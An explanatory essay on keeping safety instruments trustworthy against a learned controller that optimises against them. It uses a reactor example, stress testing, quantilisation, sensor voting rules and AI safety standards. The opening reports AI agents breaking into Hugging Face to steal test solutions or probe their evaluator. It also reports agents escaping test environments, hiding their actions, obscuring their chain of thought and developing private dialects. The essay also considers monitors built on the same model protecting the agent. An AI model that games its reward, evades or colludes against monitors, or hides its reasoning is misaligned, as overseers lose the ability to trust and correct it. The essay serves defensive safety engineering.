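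Accounts differ on why the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* relays OpenAI's earlier statement that they did it to steal solutions to the tests. Mother Jones, drawing on METR's report, describes the attack as part of the agents' research into the evaluation system. Guarding the solutions better would address the problem if the agents only wanted solutions, but if they wanted to know how their work was scored, keeping the scoring method secret gave them something to investigate.

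The evaluation system's verdict decided whether the agents succeeded, so it was not strictly a held-out instrument. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents may investigate an instrument that scores them, but weaker evidence about whether they would investigate one that has no effect on their success. The Decoder also reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done. A list of incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is.

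METR's three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to search the records because reading them by hand would have taken far too long. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. A hidden evaluator built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's mistakes, and in future it might also act to protect the agent.

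### Reasoning that graders do not read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If developers reward only the final answer and keep the reasoning for monitoring, the chain of thought serves as a held-out instrument and can contain evidence that no final answer would show. Mother Jones quotes one agent in the July incident as writing "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. The agent tried to delay, then attempted an experiment that would make it fail individually.

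This instrument becomes less useful if developers train against it. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing signs of cheating in the chain of thought can fail to stop the cheating and instead lead the model to obscure its reasoning. They also cite Drori and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that the same can happen when the monitor reads only the output.

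The way training works could explain the second finding. When a response scores well, training makes every word in it more likely, including reasoning that no grader read. Suppose a successful hack earns 3.5 points and a flag subtracts 3. If a model that plans the hack openly reveals it in its answer 40% of the time, it earns 2.3 points on average. If vague reasoning leads to more careful answers that reveal the hack only 10% of the time, it earns 3.2 points. Training then favours vague reasoning, even though the grader reads only the answers.

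It remains uncertain how large this effect is in practice, and Wong and colleagues' results do not settle the question because they trained their models without a chain of thought. Banning graders from reading the reasoning removes the most direct pressure on it, but not all of it. Developers can also bring that pressure back less obviously, by discarding training runs whose reasoning looks suspicious or by adjusting the reward until such reasoning disappears. Both practices select for reasoning that looks innocent.

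The reasoning must also stay readable, because a chain of thought in private shorthand would be a poor instrument even if nobody had ever penalized it. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, wrote that the agents in the July incident had developed their own dialect.

### Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. People can leak or work out a design, and replacing it is slower and more expensive than changing a key.

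Gashi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the motor controller whose encrypted sensor readings go through a 2oo3 vote. They think keeping the design secret is not viable, because component manufacturers publish the message formats and an attacker can buy the same controller to study. Only the keys remain secret, and in their example these are fixed in the hardware. Keys that can't be changed lose much of their advantage over a secret design, because a patient attacker could record some messages and spend five or ten years searching for the keys.

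The hidden checks on the reactor also consist of parts that are easy to replace and parts that are not.

| Secret | How an agent might learn it | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which by-product the laboratory measures | Manuals, staff notes or other documents | A new method of analysis |
| Which batches the laboratory samples | A visible clue or a leaked list | A new random draw |
| The hidden test scenarios | Many rounds of checking and retraining | New scenarios |
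| The random signal added to the heater | Access to the device that generates it | New random numbers |

If a check depends only on the last three secrets, engineers can publish the rest of its design. Suppose the laboratory has three kinds of analysis but can run only one per batch, and a controller cheats in a way that only one of them would reveal. If the laboratory always uses the same analysis, it detects the cheating either every time or never. If it chooses at random, it has a one-in-three chance of detecting the cheating in each batch and a 98% chance of detecting it at least once in ten batches. This holds even if the controller knows all three methods, as long as it can't predict the choice. If none of the three would reveal the cheating, choosing at random doesn't help.

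Secrecy can also deter cheating, but only if the other side knows that some check exists. Unpredictable checks on the reactor's batches made running hot unprofitable on average. Road tests can make cheating unprofitable for a carmaker in the same way if the regulator announces the tests but hides their locations.

EPA did something similar after the Volkswagen case. It told carmakers in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2015), that it might test any car in conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. An EPA official named Grundler said of the carmakers, "They don't need to know," and refused to describe the new tests, according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*.

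Unlike a carmaker, the reactor's controller cannot read such a letter and change its plans. It will learn to avoid failing a random check only if failing lowers its reward during training. The check then becomes part of the objective, and training can search for its blind spots. Engineers therefore cannot use the same check both to discourage cheating and as a held-out instrument. If they penalize the controller based on random laboratory tests, they need other evidence, not used in training, to find out whether it stopped overheating the reactor or found a way to suppress the by-product.

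## How can instruments be chosen and tested for an agent that searches?

Engineers can look for blind spots before the controller finds them. They give a second optimiser control of a simulated plant and reward it for reaching hazardous states that the instruments show as safe. When it finds one, they can move a sensor, add another or restrict what the controller can do, and run the search again.

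### Searching for joint blind spots

Falsification uses search and optimisation to find cases where a system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model contains no failures but is hard to apply to large, complicated systems. Falsification can handle much larger systems, but it generally cannot prove that failures are absent.

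Many falsification methods look for the run that breaks a safety condition by the widest margin. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely run that breaks it. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and receives a score for each run:

score = sum of log p(disturbance) + a bonus if the system fails, or minus the miss distance if it does not

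The method assumes that disturbances are independent across steps, so the logs of their probabilities add up to the log of the probability of the whole sequence. The miss distance measures how close the run came to a failure, which rewards the algorithm for partial progress.

Lee and Mengshoel's team used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The team counted an encounter as a failure if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a failure in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first warning.

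In another 100 encounters, each with three aircraft, the search found 25 failures. Some occurred because all three aircraft received instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they came closer together without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this flaw, which is some evidence that the method finds real problems. The algorithm was steering each encounter towards a failure, so the 18% does not measure collision risk. In almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

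The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system, did not. They ran two simulators with the same random numbers and rewarded a failure in one and safety in the other. Of 2,700 starting situations, ten led to a failure of ACAS X alone and 22 to a failure of TCAS alone.

A search for joint blind spots can likewise compare the simulated reactor with its own instruments. The optimiser could maximise the true temperature minus the middle reading, and succeed when the true temperature is above 200 °C but the middle reading is not. At a true temperature of 230 °C with normal readings, the difference is 2 degrees. Cold feed flowing past the thermocouples raises it to 12 degrees. Loose thermocouples raise it to 39 degrees, and the search succeeds because the middle reading is then 191 °C.

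However, the likelihood term needs to change. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe some of the failures they found as extremely rare in practice, such as those in which a pilot first manoeuvres against the instruction. That is reasonable for pilots, who gain nothing by manoeuvring this way, but a controller may repeat an odd manoeuvre in every batch if it increases the reward. Suppose a blind spot takes ten valve movements, each of which a human operator would make 1% of the time. Adaptive stress testing would give this sequence a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and rank almost any other sequence above it. For a learned controller, the score should penalise unlikely chance events, such as bad feed or a power dip, but not unlikely actions by the controller.

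If the search finds nothing, there may be no failure to find, or the algorithm may have missed it. Lee and Mengshoel's team raise both possibilities for the 82 encounters without a near collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures, and found them more efficiently, than the tree search used in earlier work. A failed search is therefore weak evidence about what a controller would find if its training used a better algorithm or many more tries.

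Engineers can estimate how much to trust a search that finds no unknown blind spots by planting known ones in the simulator and counting how many the search finds. If they think there is a 50% chance that the reactor has an unknown blind spot, and the search finds 16 of 20 planted ones but no others, that chance falls to 17%. If it finds only four of the 20, the chance falls only to 44%. These figures assume that the unknown blind spot is about as hard to find as the planted ones. They also cover only what the simulator contains, so much of the effort goes into modelling each sensor's surroundings.

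### Protection outside the agent's reach

Some protection does not depend on the readings that the controller has learned to lower. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, repeats the order of priority in IEC 61508: first an inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For the reactor, a safer design might be a heater too weak to bring the vessel above 200 °C even at full power. Protective devices might include a relief valve held shut by a spring until the pressure forces it open, and a hard-wired trip (a temperature switch that cuts the heater's power without software).

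| How the reactor could overheat | Weaker heater | Relief valve | Hard-wired trip with its own sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold feed or stirring cools both thermocouples | Prevents it | Helps if pressure rises with temperature | Works if its sensor is outside the cooler liquid |
| All three sensors saturate at 250 °C | Prevents it | Helps if pressure rises with temperature | Works, because it trips well below 250 °C |
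| Fusion software discards a correct reading | Prevents it | Helps if pressure rises with temperature | Works, because it bypasses the software |
| A crust insulates the vessel wall | Prevents it | Helps if pressure rises with temperature | Works only if its sensor reaches into the liquid |
| The chemical reaction produces the heat itself | No protection | Helps if the valve is large enough | May act too late, because it only cuts the heater |

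The weaker heater has the fewest gaps because it doesn't depend on a measurement, but it makes startup slower and may reduce output on cold days. The relief valve responds only to pressure, so a controller that adds a less volatile ingredient could run hot without opening it. A relief valve can also move a hazard elsewhere. At Texas City, relief valves opened to protect the tower and released liquid that went to the vent stack and escaped from there.

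A controller can affect a device even without a wire to it. If the trip's switch sits beside the thermocouples, the stirring pattern cools it as well. If the trip ends the batch, the controller's search favors actions that keep it from firing, as with the interlock. Engineers can add the switch to the simulator and use the search described above to check whether the controller could keep the switch cool while the liquid is hot.

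A controller can also make accidents more likely by relying on a sound protective device. With a 1oo2 pair of sensors, a beta of 5% and one demand every ten years, the expected accident rate was one in roughly 41,000 years. If a learned controller runs closer to the limit and causes one demand a year, the rate rises to one in about 4,100 years, although the sensors are as reliable as before. Engineers therefore need to record how often the trip acts and treat an increase as a warning, even when every trip succeeds.

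### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Another approach is to make the agent search less thoroughly. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, has the agent choose at random among the options that score well instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If only a few of those options have false scores and many are good, the agent will probably choose a good one.

Suppose engineers generate 10,000 varied controllers for the reactor, and twenty of them get the highest scores by chilling the thermocouples. The top controller is then certain to be one of those twenty. A controller picked at random from the top 50 has a 40% chance of being one of them, and one picked from the top 500 has a 4% chance. Picking from a larger group is safer here but gives up more output on average.

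Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for their model of corrupt rewards, in which true rewards range from 0 to 1. Their agent visits every state, then picks a random state whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ and stays there. They assume that at most q of the |S| states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

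The set to choose from then contains at least (1−δ)|S| states. In the worst case, q of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth δ. The agent's average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is therefore at most

1 − δ × (1 − q/((1−δ)|S|))

This is smallest when δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a limit of 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, δ is about 0.97, the agent chooses among at least 32 states, and the limit is 0.06, whereas an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost everything under the same assumptions. The limit rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are.

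Their gridworld experiment shows the same dependence. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and the good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. An ordinary learner spent almost all its time on the false tile. With four good tiles, its true reward averaged about 0.01 per step, while quantilising agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77, depending on δ. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents averaged 0.05 to 0.38. Their results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that happened to choose the false tile stayed there.

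Randomness alone does not reliably keep an agent out of corrupt states. If many actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will still spend most of its time there. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies has the same weakness. If 400 of the 500 best reactor controllers chill the thermocouples, each in a slightly different way, a random choice will pick one of them 80% of the time. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the candidate policies to earn their reward in different states, but they consider that general method impractical because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

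Ordinary training can destroy the condition that quantilisation relies on, because it fills the set of candidates with whatever scores well. The random choice therefore has to be made before strong optimisation, or from a set that engineers have kept varied. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens when the agent's actions change which rewards are corrupt, as the reactor controller might do by shaking its thermocouples loose.

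The guarantee also applies only to an average, which may be the wrong measure when the risk is an explosion. If a plant draws a new controller for each batch and 4% of draws are cheats, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 batches is 98%. If the plant draws one controller and keeps it, the chance stays at 4%, but a bad draw then affects every batch. Quantilisation makes most sense where an occasional bad choice is tolerable, or where a relief valve or trip can contain it.

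### Voting rules and false alarms

Engineers choose a voting rule by balancing missed hazards against needless shutdowns. The table assumes that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and a 2% chance per month of a false alarm, and that errors are independent. A 2oo2 system has two sensors and shuts down only when both signal a hazard.

| Rule | Missed hazards | Months with a needless shutdown | Sensors an agent must mislead |
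|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 0.01% | 4% | 2 |
| 2oo2 | 2% | 0.04% | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2 |
| 1oo3 | 0.0001% | 5.9% | 3 |

For chance failures, 2oo3 is a good compromise. With an agent that searches, the last column matters more. The 2oo2 pair is the worst choice, because misleading either sensor is enough to prevent a trip. Under 2oo3, the reactor's controller needs to mislead only the two thermocouples. Under 1oo2 with one thermocouple and the infrared sensor, it would have to mislead two different kinds of instrument.

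Under 2oo3, an agent penalised for shutdowns can gain by misleading only one sensor if the sensors are noisy, though it would gain nothing if they were exact. Suppose the reactor is slightly too hot, so that each sensor independently signals for a shutdown 90% of the time.

| Rule | Shutdown chance, no sensor misled | One misled | Two misled | Three misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 99% | 90% | 0% | – |
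| 2oo2 | 81% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2oo3 | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1oo3 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |

If the agent loses 8,000 points for a shutdown, it gains an average of about 1,300 points by misleading one sensor under 2oo3, 720 under 1oo2 and 72 under 1oo3. The 1oo3 rule therefore gives the agent the least reward for partial progress toward preventing a shutdown, and it still works 90% of the time when the stirring pattern cools both thermocouples.

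Its drawback is false alarms, which can encourage tampering. Even a controller that keeps the reactor at a safe temperature gains by cooling a sensor that often trips for no reason. Once the controller has learned to do this, the sensor will also fail to trip during a real hazard. Operators have a similar incentive to switch off a sensor that keeps stopping production.

A milder response to a single alarm reduces both problems. An alarm from any one of the three sensors could lower the heater's power until someone has compared the readings, while alarms from two would shut the plant down. The plant then loses a little output to a single false alarm instead of a whole batch. The milder response must still cool the reactor, because the one sensor that sounded the alarm may be the only correct one.

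Protecting a few voters well can also be better than adding more. Wang and colleagues also give the attacker and the defender of their nine components 18 units of resources each, and whoever puts more units on a component controls it. If the defender puts two units on each of nine voters, an attacker who puts three on each of six defeats the majority. If the defender uses six units for three decoys and puts four on each of three voters, the same attack fails and the vote is right 97% of the time. But an attacker who then concentrates on four components lowers this to 66%. For the reactor, shielding three sensors from the feed and the stirrer may be better than adding six exposed ones, although engineers should expect the controller to find the next-easiest weakness to exploit.

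The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a broader case against adding protection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argues that more guards at nuclear sites can reduce security in three ways. A new guard might be an insider who helps an attacker, guards may neglect their duties because they rely on one another, and managers may take greater risks because they feel better protected. In the first case, if each guard has a 0.1% chance of being a saboteur, the chance of having at least one saboteur rises from 1% with ten guards to 4.9% with 50.

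All three mechanisms have counterparts in a plant. A new sensor can give the controller one more reading to exploit, technicians may postpone repairs because other sensors still work, and managers may let the reactor run hotter. At a beta of 15%, a second sensor improves protection about sixfold, so the benefit is lost if managers respond by allowing six times as many demands.

Defenders of redundancy can reply that Sagan's mechanisms show these side effects are possible, but not how large they usually are. The insider problem depends on what one guard can do alone. If opening a vault takes two people, one saboteur is not enough, just as one misled sensor cannot defeat a 1oo2 pair. The other two effects come from how people manage the plant, and managers can counter them by setting repair deadlines and keeping the temperature limit fixed when they add a sensor. Sagan's argument is therefore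 a good reason to check what else changes when a sensor is added, but it does little to justify leaving the sensor out.

### What the standards require

Existing standards give engineers little specific direction on learned controllers. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a comment on TR 5469, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

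TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as by changing how often the function has to act. Level D requires enough separation that the AI has no effect on the safety function, and the report's example is a software sandbox.

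The reactor controller belongs at level C because it changes the demand rate. A sandbox would not bring it to level D, because isolated software can still open a valve, and the cold feed can then reach the safety system's thermocouples. An assessor therefore has to examine the pipes and the liquid as well as the computers.

ISO/IEC (2024) also discusses a technical "supervisor" that approves or overrides an AI system's decisions, such as a second safety instrumented system. It cautions that this may not be feasible for highly complex decisions or for systems that have learned new behaviour. A human supervisor can also add risk. The report's example is a driver who doesn't know about black ice and takes over from a car that was driving slowly because of it. Systems that keep learning in use can depart from their original specification, so the report advises great care before using them at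 levels A to C.

TR 5469 mentions reward hacking. The table of contents in Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, lists it under problems of learning from the environment, and lists redundancy and diversity under system architecture. But the report's general account of technical risk reduction distinguishes only two kinds of fault, random hardware faults and systematic faults, as IEC 61508 does.

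A blind spot that a controller exploits, such as one left by a badly placed thermocouple, can count as a systematic fault. But this classification does not indicate how often the fault will matter. A misplaced sensor might cause trouble once in ten years under a conventional controller and in every batch under a controller that has learned to chill the sensor.

The technical specification TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is meant to set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Part 3 will give examples, and the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. TR 5469 cites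 the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is also under revision.

According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of TS 22440 includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. That covers deliberate attackers, but the published scope does not name the controller itself as a source of chosen faults. Engineers can still treat it as one within the present framework by adding "the controller makes this sensor read low" to each instrument's hazard analysis and assuming that this will happen whenever the controller can cause it and gain from it.
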